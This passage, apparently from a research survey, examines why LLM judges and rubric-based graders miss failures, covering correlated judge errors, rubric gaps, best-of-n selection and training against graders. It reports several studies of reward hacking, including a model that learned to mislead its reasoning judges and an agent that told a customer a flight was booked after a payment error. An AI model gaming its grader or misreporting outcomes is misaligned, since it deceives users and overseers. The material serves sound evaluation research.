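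How much a panel helps depends on whether its members miss the same errors. Suppose each of three judges misses 20 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same error only 0.2³ = 0.8 percent of the time, so a team that investigates every flag would find 99.2 percent of errors. If they all miss the same errors, the team finds only 80 percent. A panel can also raise more false alarms than a single judge. If each judge wrongly flags 15 percent of sound outputs, and these false alarms are independent, the three together would flag 1 − 0.85³, or 39 percent, of sound outputs.

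Real models are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they guessed at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random guessing.

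Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A team that picks the two best available judges may therefore end up with a pair that makes unusually similar mistakes.

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. This judge overrated most models that were less accurate than itself and underrated those that were more accurate. An invented example shows why. The judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and when it and another model both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time.

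| Number of questions | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and model both right | 56 | 77 |
| Only the judge right | 24 | 3 |
| Only the model right | 4 | 13 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 10 | 4 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 6 | 3 |
| **Model's true score** | **60** | **90** |
| **Score by the judge's answers** | **66** | **81** |

The judge accepts any answer that matches its own, so the weaker model gains 10 points from errors it shares with the judge and loses 4 that it deserved. The stronger model gains 4 points and loses 13. Together, these changes shrink a true difference of 30 points to 15. Deutsch and colleagues predicted this effect for translation, where a system loses points for improving on the grader. An ordinary judge also reads the model's reasoning, which might change its verdict, so the distortion could be smaller in practice.

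*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 MMLU Pro questions on which all 37 of its models were marked wrong. If the models had guessed at random, about 23 percent would have chosen the most popular wrong answer. All 37 chose the same answer on one question, and 36 did on six others. At least some of this agreement comes from flaws in the test, so the models weren't always wrong.

Such flaws could also make accurate models look more alike than they are. If the answer key is wrong on 3 of 100 questions, those questions might account for 3 of a weak model's 40 apparent errors but 3 of a strong model's 10. Two strong models that both answer those questions correctly will be counted as making the same error each time. Kim and colleagues' main finding probably doesn't depend on this, since agreement was well above chance for nearly all pairs of models, but it may partly explain why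 better models' errors looked more similar.

The most recent measurement covers a field where models have presumably had less training. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model reached 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent, but a team without the answers could not tell which model to believe.

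Shared errors, the benchmark's explanation for the vote's poor result, are only part of the explanation. A vote that counts 14 less accurate models equally with the best one could lose to it even if their errors were less similar. The 98.4 percent is still encouraging for somebody looking for failures. Disagreement among judges is a useful reason to send an item to an expert, as long as there aren't too many disagreements to check. But items on which all the judges agree and are wrong would never reach the expert.

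A team can correct some of a judge's errors by having people grade a small sample, measuring how far off the judge is, and adjusting the judge's scores on a much larger set. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2025) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model under assessment, no such method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. A team that would need 1,000 expert grades without a judge would still need at least 500 with such a judge. This limit applies especially to the newest models, for which a more accurate judge may not exist.

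### Which new failures a judge's knowledge catches

A judge's knowledge can help it catch failures that nobody anticipated, because that knowledge isn't organised around a list of failure types. Suppose an update causes a medical chatbot to confuse micrograms with milligrams. A judge that has learned the usual doses of common medicines can flag an answer that recommends a dose a thousand times too high, even if the judge's designers never thought about units.

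But the same judge may pass a mistake that is common in the text that both it and the chatbot trained on. If thousands of web pages contain the same outdated first-aid advice, the chatbot is more likely to repeat it and the judge is more likely to accept it.

A judge can make errors when information has changed since its training. If the recommended dose changed last month, a judge trained before then may flag the chatbot's correct answer and approve an outdated one. A second judge with a similar training cutoff would probably agree with both verdicts.

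A simpler check with different weaknesses can therefore be more useful than another language model. For translated leaflets, a short program that compares the numbers in the source with those in the translation would catch a change from 5 to 50 milligrams even if the sentence sounds natural. It would raise some false alarms, such as when a translator writes "five" instead of "5". Someone also has to anticipate errors in numbers before writing the program.

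## Failures that the rubric has no place for

An LLM judge can have all the evidence and knowledge it needs to detect a failure, and even describe the failure correctly, without affecting the evaluation's result. This is the unrecorded detection defined at the start. It can happen because the rubric determines which of the judge's comments can affect a score, and most teams act on the scores and seldom read the comments.

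### From criteria to a verdict

A typical rubric is a list of criteria that the judge marks as met or unmet. *Autorubric* (2026) gives a simple formula for combining the marks. If criterion i has weight wᵢ, and cᵢ is 1 if the output meets it and 0 if it doesn't, then

score = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose a rubric for a research answer has one core finding with weight 3, two supporting points with weight 2 each, and a minor detail with weight 1. An answer that lacks only the detail scores 7/8, or 0.875, and one that lacks only the core finding scores 5/8, or 0.625. A team that passes everything above 0.8 will accept the first and reject the second. But an answer that meets all four criteria and also contains an invented quotation scores 8/8, because the formula has no term that deducts points for invented quotations.

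*RubricCraft* (2026) describes a more ordinary gap in a rubric. A user asks an AI agent to add a column of totals to one sheet of a sales workbook and leave the other sheets alone. The rubric checks that the column exists, that the totals are right and that the other sheets are unchanged. One attempt enters a formula in each row, and another apparently enters plain numbers. Both get full marks, but only the formulas will update when somebody corrects a sales figure.

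### The food-ordering agent

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied this in a real product, an agent that takes food and drink orders in conversation. They tested the version for a Singapore coffee brand, using a program that generated conversations in English or Mandarin with five to nine customer messages each. An LLM judge gave each conversation a separate pass or fail for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a note about a suspected bug. A separate automatic gate then decided whether the conversation as a whole had passed.

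To find out what the gate missed, people read the full transcripts, including the agent's calls to other programs. Zhang and colleagues report that these readers found nine recurring problems in one batch, of which the gate caught two. In a batch of 100 conversations, the readers confirmed 23 defects, and the gate caught none. With so few cases, the 95 percent confidence intervals for recall are wide, from 6 to 55 percent in the first batch and from 0 to 14 percent in the second.

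According to the paper's numbering, the 100 conversations in the second batch include the 31 from the first, and none of the 100 failed the gate. If these are the same conversations, the gate can't have caught the two problems. The problems may instead have been found in a log where the system records the judge's low scores.

Over all the batches, the reviewers confirmed 30 recurring problems:

| Kind of problem | Number | Matching heading in the rubric |
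|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of the order | 8 | None |
| Knowledge and use of tools | 8 | Partly covered by intent |
| Brand voice | 7 | Brand voice |
| Rules on confirmation and budget | 3 | None |
| Recovering after a problem | 2 | None |
| Safety, such as allergens | 2 | None |

The rubric therefore had no heading for half of the problems. In one conversation, a customer asks for the total for a flat white, then asks how much caffeine it has and whether it is stronger than a latte. The customer then writes, "ok cool, just confirm my order," referring to the order the agent proposed three messages earlier. In such conversations, the agent is known to lose track of the proposal or change the price without saying so. A cheerful confirmation would suit the coffee brand whether or not the drink and price were right, and the judge reported no failure.

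In other conversations the judge did note such problems. It added bug notes to 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of these notes described a defect in the order confirmation or the cart. The judge scored 113 of the 114 under brand voice, apparently because the other headings were not vague enough to include them. A developer investigating failed orders probably wouldn't look there.

None of the 125 notes made a conversation fail, because the gate didn't use the judge's scores or notes. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke one of a few fixed rules. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, it had recorded 121 failures, all because the agent gave no response.

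The result of 0 out of 23 therefore reflects how the company set up its gate, not how many defects the judge detected. The gate would have passed the same 100 conversations even with a perfect judge and a perfect rubric. New headings for cart and confirmation errors would help only if the company also connected the scores to the gate.

### Whether the judge's notes were right

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detected the defects but the system discarded its notes. This is plausible, but they sorted the notes by keyword and don't report how many described a real defect. In a separate check, two people labelled 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 19 percent and the other in 11 percent, whereas the judge had written notes on 57 percent of the conversations it graded. Unless the two people missed most of the defects, many of the notes were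 probably false alarms. If the gate had failed every conversation with a note, it would have failed more than half of them.

The study covers one product at one coffee brand, and its authors work for Lumivate, the company behind the agent. The 23 defects rest mainly on one analyst's reading. The generated conversations contained an unusually large share of complicated orders, so the gate might do better with real customers. It is unclear how many other companies have a gate that doesn't act on its judge's verdicts. The mismatch between the headings and the problems seems more likely to be found elsewhere, because a team has to choose its headings before it knows how its product will fail.

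### Defects that span several turns

Zhang and colleagues rate the judge's detection as "medium" for defects visible in a single message, such as an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language. They rate it "low" for items that wrongly appear in the cart, and close to none for a lost order like the flat white. Detecting the last two requires comparing messages. The confirmation of the flat white, for example, may look fine until someone compares it with the earlier price.

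These ratings are given in words rather than as measured rates, and they are hard to reconcile with the 105 notes about order confirmation. They make more sense if "detection" means a recorded failure. The paper says in one place that the judge scored the transcript and in another that it scored the final reply, so it is unclear what the judge received. If it received only the final reply, it lacked the evidence, and no rubric could have helped. If it received the whole conversation, a criterion such as "the confirmed order matches the last proposal" might well have helped. Zhang and colleagues propose giving the judge the contents of the cart before and after each message, so that it would not have to reconstruct them.

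### How accurately judges apply a criterion

A more detailed rubric helps only if judges can apply it. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether they can on 2,458 cases, each with an output, one criterion and a human label for whether the output met it. The outputs were research reports and records of AI agents working on software. The table gives balanced accuracy, in percent, for three strong judges.

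| Type of criterion | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports: format | 95.1 | 95.6 | 93.6 |
| Reports: numbers | 93.3 | 93.8 | 91.9 |
| Reports: logic | 86.4 | 95.7 | 91.2 |
| Reports: facts | 91.0 | 93.8 | 90.3 |
| Software: requested outcome | 86.4 | 84.7 | 86.5 |
| Software: planning and progress | 92.6 | 83.7 | 82.7 |
| Software: use of tools | 89.7 | 90.3 | 81.8 |
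| Software: rules | 88.9 | 87.3 | 89.0 |

Peng and colleagues stress the remaining errors, but when scored against the final labels, human annotators averaged only 94.5 on the reports and 90.5 on the software records. The best judges were therefore about as accurate as a person. The software records were harder, perhaps because they were about seven times as long and the evidence was spread over many steps.

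Judges often made the mistake of accepting partial evidence that a criterion was met. In an example based on a real case, an agent had hidden instructions not to reveal secret keys and not to mention this rule. When a user asked for a key, the agent refused and named the rule. The criterion required the agent to avoid quoting its hidden instructions, and the judge marked it as met because the agent had kept the key secret. Judges also made the opposite mistake of adding requirements that weren't in the criterion.

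*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on 3,486 instruction-following cases. Accuracy varied widely by judge and type of criterion. GPT-4o was right 61 percent of the time about whether items were in the required order, while gpt-oss-120b was right 95 percent of the time. All four judges were right between 71 and 82 percent of the time about whether a chatbot had stayed in its assigned role.

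Qwen3 scored 91 percent and gpt-oss-120b 89 percent when judging the ordering agent's coherence across several turns. Both scores were above the judges' overall averages, although o3-mini scored only 74 percent. At least some judges can therefore check a property that spans several messages when the rubric includes a criterion for it.

These figures probably understate judges' accuracy in ordinary use, because Pan and colleagues kept only criteria on which their four labelling models had at first disagreed. The labels also came from models, and they matched human labels in 85 percent of a sample of 160. On the hard cases, o3 had the highest balanced accuracy, at 84.8 percent, compared with 56.0 percent for GPT-4o. But o3 was one of the two models that had decided those labels, so its lead is weak evidence that it judges better.

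Graders can also be less accurate when they check a long rubric in one call. GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy was 82 percent when it checked each criterion in a separate call and 70 percent when it checked the whole list at once. In tests by Peng and colleagues, putting four or five criteria into one call made every judge less accurate on the software records, often by more than ten points. A team that adds a criterion for every failure it can think of must either pay for many more calls or accept more mistakes on the criteria it already had.

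Both benchmarks start from a written criterion, so neither can measure what happens to a defect that no criterion mentions.

### Rubrics written by models

Writing good criteria for every task is slow, so many teams have a model write them. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared model-written rubrics with human-written ones on 1,147 pairs of answers, where the judge had to pick the answer people preferred. With no rubric, Gemini 3 Flash was right 56.4 percent of the time. Writing its own rubric first raised this only to 58.0 percent, while a human rubric raised it to 85.3 percent. All seven judges in this comparison were more accurate with human rubrics than with their own, by 22 to 28 percentage points.

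The model-written rubrics included only 26 to 54 percent of the human criteria, depending on the method, and most of the model-written criteria matched nothing in the human rubrics. For example, one user asked for a program that could convert every database query from one query language to another, which is unrealistic. The human rubric required the answer to admit this, while the model's rubric required a particular software library and complete coverage. As a result, the judge accepted a program falsely described as handling every case and rejected an honest partial solution.

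The researchers chose many of the pairs because the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, so the difference may be smaller on ordinary answers. But that choice probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since the judges graded the same pairs with both kinds of rubric.

Even with a human-written rubric, a judge could detect a failure and still not count it. One user needed a complete replacement for a piece of code, and the rubric required one. The judge wrote that answer B failed this requirement, then chose B for its better explanation. The verdict again didn't reflect a failure the judge had detected, but this time the rubric covered that failure. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues suggest marking some criteria as binding, so that better style can't make up for failing them.

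Requiring an output to meet every criterion can also make a rubric reject correct outputs. If a correct output meets criterion i with probability pᵢ, and the criteria are independent, it meets all k criteria with probability p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ. With twelve criteria at 0.9 each, this is 0.9¹², or 28 percent.

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a set of twelve model-written checks passed at most 4.2 percent of correct reports, while six hand-written checks passed at least 95.8 percent of them and caught every flawed report. When the judges were given no checks and asked only for an overall verdict, Claude Sonnet passed every report that had left out a finding, and the stronger Claude Opus passed 75 percent of them.

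Model-written rubrics can still be useful. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested them on customer-service agents. In one run, the booking system returned a payment error, but the agent told the customer the flight was booked. A general-purpose judge passed this run, while a judge with criteria specific to such tasks failed it. Of 52 failed runs, the general-purpose judge passed six and the task-specific judge passed three. This is an improvement, but the sample is small.

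Models may find it harder to choose among possible criteria than to think of them. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) found that models given the relevant documents could produce many of the criteria that experts had used, but an automatic ranking then left many of these out of the short final rubric. A rubric can therefore omit a failure type that its writer thought of, leaving the judge nowhere to record it.

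### Asking for anything else that is wrong

Experts leave gaps too. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted errors in the records of medical AI agents. The benchmark's grader, which has reference answers, caught 91 percent of them but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. An agent can reach the right decision without the test that should justify it, so a grader that checks only the decision will miss the omission. A majority vote of LLM judges caught 87 percent of the planted errors. Adding a program that checked for required steps raised this to 97 percent, but someone had to anticipate skipped steps to write that program.

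An obvious remedy is to add an open-ended line to the rubric. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) includes "other issues" among its 13 types of agent misbehaviour, and the ordering agent's judge had a field for suspected bugs. Such a line lets the judge record failures that nobody anticipated, but its value depends on how many real failures the judge records there and how many false ones.

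Scientific papers are a good test because they can be wrong in many ways that nobody has listed. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker to look for mistakes in 60 published AI papers. The checker reported 316, and researchers confirmed 263 of them (83 percent). The checker is useful for a search without a reference answer, but it missed 40 percent of the 90 mistakes that the team planted. Planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

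The rate of false alarms depends heavily on the subject. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), an adjudication panel judged only 3 percent of the strongest systems' general criticisms to be clearly false, but 30 percent of their mathematical objections to astrophysics papers and 67 percent of those to machine-learning papers. A more structured prompt roughly halved the number of general criticisms. On the machine-learning papers, it cut GPT-5.5's total from 131 flags to 69, but the false ones only from 12 to 9. The prompt therefore mostly removed criticisms that were not clearly false, which is a drawback for a team hoping to find failures it didn't expect, though some of those criticisms may have been too trivial to matter.

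Open-ended instructions seem to work less well on long records. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) warns that a judge asked only once to criticise an agent's whole run tends to comment on whatever stands out near the end. The paper instead uses a judge that fills in a separate section for each stage of the work. This format tells the judge where to look without listing what might be wrong there, so the judge may miss fewer unexpected failures than it would with a list of defects.

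False alarms matter more as a product improves. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), from the education company MagicSchool, reports that once real failures were rare, false alarms far outnumbered them even at a rate of 1 percent, and overwhelmed the analysts who reviewed the flags. Analysts in that position may well stop reading the notes.

A second judge can check the first judge's notes before a person reads them. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives its second judge the task, the answer and the proposed failure, and asks whether the failure is present and whether it does substantial harm. The second judge doesn't receive the rubric, so it can confirm a failure that no criterion covers. In the flat white example, it would also need the earlier messages.

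## What happens when a system acts on the grader's score

In most of the tests so far, the outputs didn't depend on the grader. A team collected photographs, recordings or answers and then scored them, so a defect in one output per thousand could cause at most one wrong score per thousand. But many teams also use scores to choose between outputs or to train the program that makes them, which can make a missed defect much more common. The nonsense essays and the summaries built to maximise QuestEval were deliberate attempts to mislead a grader, but the same thing can happen when nobody intends it.

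### Choosing the best of many outputs

Suppose a program writes 100 answers to a question and a team keeps the one with the highest score. Let the score be S = Q + E, where Q is the answer's true quality and E is the grader's error. Q and E are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

The variances add, so S has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the winning score averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of any score:

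E[Q | S] = S/2

The chosen answer's expected quality is therefore only about 1.8. On average, the grader scores a random answer correctly, but it overrates the chosen one by about 1.8. Selection still helps, since a random answer has an expected quality of 0, but a perfect grader would have picked one with a quality of 2.5.

If the grader's error has variance v, the winner's expected score is 2.51·√(1 + v) and its expected quality is 2.51/√(1 + v). Going from an accurate grader with v = 0.25 to a poor one with v = 4 raises the winner's expected score from 2.8 to 5.6 but lowers its expected quality from 2.2 to 1.1.

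When a grader's errors are normally distributed, the expected quality of the highest-scoring answer always rises as the pool of answers grows. This isn't true when the errors have heavier tails, meaning that very large errors are more common. If the errors follow a power law, for instance, an extremely high score is nearly always due to a large error, and the expected quality of the highest-scoring answer falls back towards the average as the pool grows.

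A missed failure type can be even worse, because the grader's largest errors then occur on bad outputs. Suppose one answer in 100 has a defect that lowers its quality by 3 but raises its score by 8. The table compares the winner's expected score and quality with and without this defect.

| Answers to choose from | Score, no defect | Quality, no defect | Score, with defect | Quality, with defect |
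|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 6.6 | −1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 10.1 | −1.9 |

This blind spot would be easy to overlook in an ordinary test of the grader, because it lowers the rank correlation between score and quality only from 0.69 to about 0.64. But if 1 percent of answers have the defect, a pool of 100 contains at least one such answer 63 percent of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and that answer nearly always gets the highest score.

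Training on the score can do more damage than using it to select among answers, because training changes what the model produces. A defect that occurs once in 100,000 answers will rarely appear in a pool of 100. But if training happens to reward the defect a few times, the model produces it more often, and training then rewards it more often.

### A speech program trained on a quality predictor

Speech enhancement programs usually learn from pairs of noisy and clean recordings. A reference-free quality predictor could replace the clean recordings, so a team could train on any noisy audio it has. *Hallucination in Perceptual Metric-Driven Speech Enhancement Networks* (Close, Hain and Goetze, 2024) examines what can go wrong when a program is trained this way.

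They fitted a predictor to listeners' ratings, using features from the speech recogniser Whisper. Its correlation with the ratings averaged 0.91 over three test sets, compared with 0.82 for NISQA. They then trained an enhancement program to minimise

L = α · L_spec + (1 − α) · (1 − D)²

where L_spec measures the difference between the enhanced recording and the clean one, and D is the predictor's score, which is at most 1. At α = 1 the program learns only from clean recordings, and at α = 0 only from the predictor. Close and colleagues trained eleven versions, five of which are in the table. PESQ and STOI are older graders that compare a recording with the clean original, PESQ for quality (up to 4.5) and STOI for intelligibility (up to 1).

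| Recording | Predictor's score | PESQ | STOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean original | 0.67 | 4.50 | 1.00 |
| Noisy input | 0.58 | 1.97 | 0.92 |
| Enhanced, α = 1 | 0.65 | 2.99 | 0.95 |
| Enhanced, α = 0.9 | 0.68 | 2.93 | 0.94 |
| Enhanced, α = 0.5 | 0.77 | 2.65 | 0.93 |
| Enhanced, α = 0.1 | 0.76 | 2.37 | 0.91 |
| Enhanced, α = 0 | 0.88 | 1.43 | 0.41 |

The version trained only on the predictor turned speech into apparently meaningless sound, which the predictor scored far above clean speech. The mixed versions still enhanced the speech, but they added a speech-like artefact to the first half second, where recordings in this collection often have a short pause. The artefact didn't resemble the noise in the input, and it became more prominent as the predictor's weight increased. Close and colleagues think the predictor had learned to rate such sounds highly and the enhancement program then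 learned to add them. They infer this from the pattern and didn't test it directly.

Sixteen listeners could apparently hear the artefact, though they seem to have treated it as background noise. Their average overall rating was 4.42 for α = 1, 4.25 for α = 0.9, 3.63 for α = 0.5 and 3.94 for α = 0.1, compared with 3.67 for the noisy input. With only three recordings per version, the order of α = 0.5 and α = 0.1 means little. The published ratings don't include the version with α = 0.

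DNSMOS, which was not used in this training, scored the meaningless output 2.42 overall and the noisy input 3.36. But DNSMOS has the same weakness when a program trains on it. Close and colleagues had entered such a program in CHiME-7, a speech enhancement competition whose first stage used DNSMOS. The program did best in that stage but came last among the entries that went on to the listening test.

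Its successor, *Multi-CMGAN+/+* (Close, Ravenscroft and colleagues, 2023), was built around a trainable copy of DNSMOS. During training, the researchers kept updating the copy with real DNSMOS scores for the program's latest outputs so that it would stay accurate on them. The best version raised the overall DNSMOS score on real recordings from 2.84 to 3.42. On simulated recordings with clean originals, however, its output matched the original less well than the noisy input did. The signal-to-distortion ratio fell from 6.59 to 3.36 decibels, even though the training also included comparisons with clean speech. Updating the copy can bring it closer to DNSMOS, but this doesn't correct errors in DNSMOS itself.

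### Revising an answer on a judge's advice

Many systems have a model revise its answer after a judge criticises it. A false alarm can then turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Kumar and colleagues tested this on IFEval, a collection of instructions with requirements, such as length, keywords and format, that a program can check. They started with 1,080 answers that had to meet 1,664 requirements. The model that wrote each answer revised it once, with access to the instruction.

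They repeated the experiment on HaluEval's questions and on GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic problems. The table gives the percentage of requirements met or questions answered correctly. "Material" means the instruction for IFEval, the supporting knowledge for HaluEval and the problem for GSM8K.

| Feedback before the revision | IFEval | HaluEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, original answer | 84 | 77 | 88 |
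| From a judge without the material | 70 | 73 | 85 |
| A bare request to revise | 87 | 74 | 69 |
| From a judge with the material | 88 | 78 | 86 |
| A true report from the checker | 90 | 81 | 91 |

On IFEval, the judge without the instruction led the model to fix 90 unmet requirements and break 331 that it had already met. With the bare request, the model fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of the 331 broken requirements, and the other 146 were side effects of edits aimed at something else. When the process was repeated for three rounds on a subset of 300 answers, the share of requirements met fell from 85 percent to 73, then 71, then 68 percent.

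Few teams would use a judge that hasn't received the task, but a judge may well receive the user's request without the rules that the company keeps in separate hidden instructions. When Kumar and colleagues simulated this on the same 300 answers, acting on the judge's feedback lowered the share by 8 points, whereas the bare request raised it by about 6. Acting only on the judge's most severe complaint reduced the harm but didn't remove it.

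The results are weaker on the other two tasks. On HaluEval, the judge without the knowledge did not do measurably more harm than the bare request. On GSM8K, the judge's effect was within the margin of error, and the bare request was by far the worst option, turning 69 of 265 correct solutions into incorrect ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can check a format rule by rereading the instruction but has nothing new to consult about a finished calculation, so a request to revise may prompt it to change a correct answer.

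The benefit of a better-informed judge also depended on which model judged. The main runs used Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged instead, feedback based on the material raised scores on all three tasks, by 7, 16 and 6 points, while feedback without it still lowered all three. Most of these scores are more reliable than the study's matching of complaints to errors, because no language model judged the revised answers. HaluEval is a partial exception, since an entailment model decided some cases.

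### Reward models and over-optimisation

A reward model is a learned grader whose scores are used to train another model. Typically, people compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the other model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied how far such training can go. They used one grader in place of human raters and trained reward models on its preferences. According to the summary in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the score that grader gave rose as training continued, then peaked and fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

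Many recent experiments replace the reward model with an LLM judge and use a training method called GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the program converts each reward R into

A = (R − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training then makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Only differences within the group matter, so if all the answers are wrong and the judge accepts one of them, training reinforces that one.

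Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured the effect on GSM8K, where the true answers are known. The judges received the problem and the proposed solution but no reference answer. The table shows results for the smaller of the two models Wang trained (0.5 billion parameters), before training and after 150 steps.

| Source of the reward | Share the judge accepts | Share correct |
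|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
| True answers | – | 0.33 → 0.32 |

Some of the wrong answers that the judges accepted looked ordinary. In one that the 7B judge accepted, the larger model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

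Average accuracy rose by no more than 0.04 in any of the twelve pairings of a model with a judge. For the larger model, the judges were probably the reason, because training on true answers raised its accuracy by 0.054. For the smaller model, even true answers gave no clear gain, so the judges don't explain the lack of improvement, though they probably caused the steep declines. Judges that were better at telling right from wrong answers before training generally ended up accepting fewer wrong ones, with a rank correlation of −0.69. All these models are tiny by current standards, and the runs were short.

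### Training against rubrics

No program can check medical advice or scientific explanations, so teams often use the weighted rubric score described earlier as the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models this way with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. They compared both judges with a panel of three leading models that applied the same rubrics.

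With the weak judge, the reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, at the start of training, the panel unanimously rejected 39 percent of the criteria that the weak judge had newly marked as met. By the end, that share had risen to 65 percent. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. The judges made familiar mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a criterion.

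The stronger judge solved only part of the problem. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the model trained with the stronger judge on 86 percent of prompts. When it compared overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78 percent. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

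Mahmoud and colleagues think the content of the rubrics explains this, because about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight went to criteria for including something and only about 9 percent to criteria for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. This part of the evidence is correlational, and they had the resources for only one training run per set-up.

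*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the criteria. After a four-billion-parameter model was trained on medical rubrics, its rubric score on the HealthBench benchmark rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria, which training had not used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. A language model applied the criteria in both tests, but two judges without any rubric also preferred the original model's medical answers.

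A weighted sum lets an answer make up for missing the crucial advice by including easier points. The researchers confirmed this by editing the untrained model's answers. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. When they grouped the same criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, the trained model's score on the physicians' criteria rose from 26.0 to 34.9. Rewriting the groups and adding conditions that void them raised it to 36.8. Limiting the length of answers hardly helped.

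A similar measure of appropriateness fell by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but rose by 16 in writing. A rising total score can also hide declines within the rubric. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found that some aspects of quality systematically got worse as the total increased.

### Attempts to limit the damage

Stopping training early can preserve most of the benefit if somebody notices when to stop. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on medical rubrics, a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240, then averaged 28.2 percent over steps 400 to 600. The training judge's score kept rising to 72 percent, so it didn't show when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues found a possible signal that needs no second judge. It measures how closely a model's usual answers resemble those it gives when shown the rubric, and it peaked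 within 100 steps of the panel's score in all four runs. But the panel's score was itself based on the rubric, so this signal may miss failures the rubric doesn't cover.

Sometimes there is no good point to stop. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the score on the physicians' criteria had already fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 after 50 steps.

Another common limit is a KL penalty, which subtracts more from the reward the further the model's outputs move from those of the original model. In the same study, the penalty restored the lost quality only when it was strong enough to prevent the model from learning much. Yang and colleagues instead left out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so no criterion always earned reward. On science questions, this reduced the fall from the peak to 16.4 points, compared with 21.5 without it, and did not lower the peak.

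One remedy is to collect new human ratings of outputs that contain the new defect. If listeners rated recordings with the speech artefact, for example, a predictor retrained on those ratings could learn to score such recordings lower. None of the experiments above tried this with human ratings. It would also work only for defects that raters can notice, and they would miss many of the fluent wrong words discussed earlier.

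A separate, stronger judge can help detect when a model is exploiting its training judge, but it may have the same weakness. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the standard and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Models trained against judges that gave a score without reasoning first showed the usual pattern: they received high rewards from their own judge, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither a KL penalty nor rubrics prevented it.

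Liu and colleagues read the outputs of one model trained against judges that reasoned before scoring, and found that it had learned to mislead the judges instead of doing what users asked. Such judges had seemed to solve the problem, because models trained against them also received high scores from gpt-oss-120b. The model that misled the judges also beat a baseline in about 90 percent of comparisons on the creative-writing part of a popular benchmark, where GPT-4.1 was the judge. gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect the pattern after Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions several times to address it.

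## How missed failure types are found and counted

Liu and colleagues read their model's outputs and found that the outputs were misleading its judges. Reading is slow, so researchers also use faster methods. Some can reveal a failure type that nobody has listed, while others only measure how often a grader misses the listed types.

### Planting known errors

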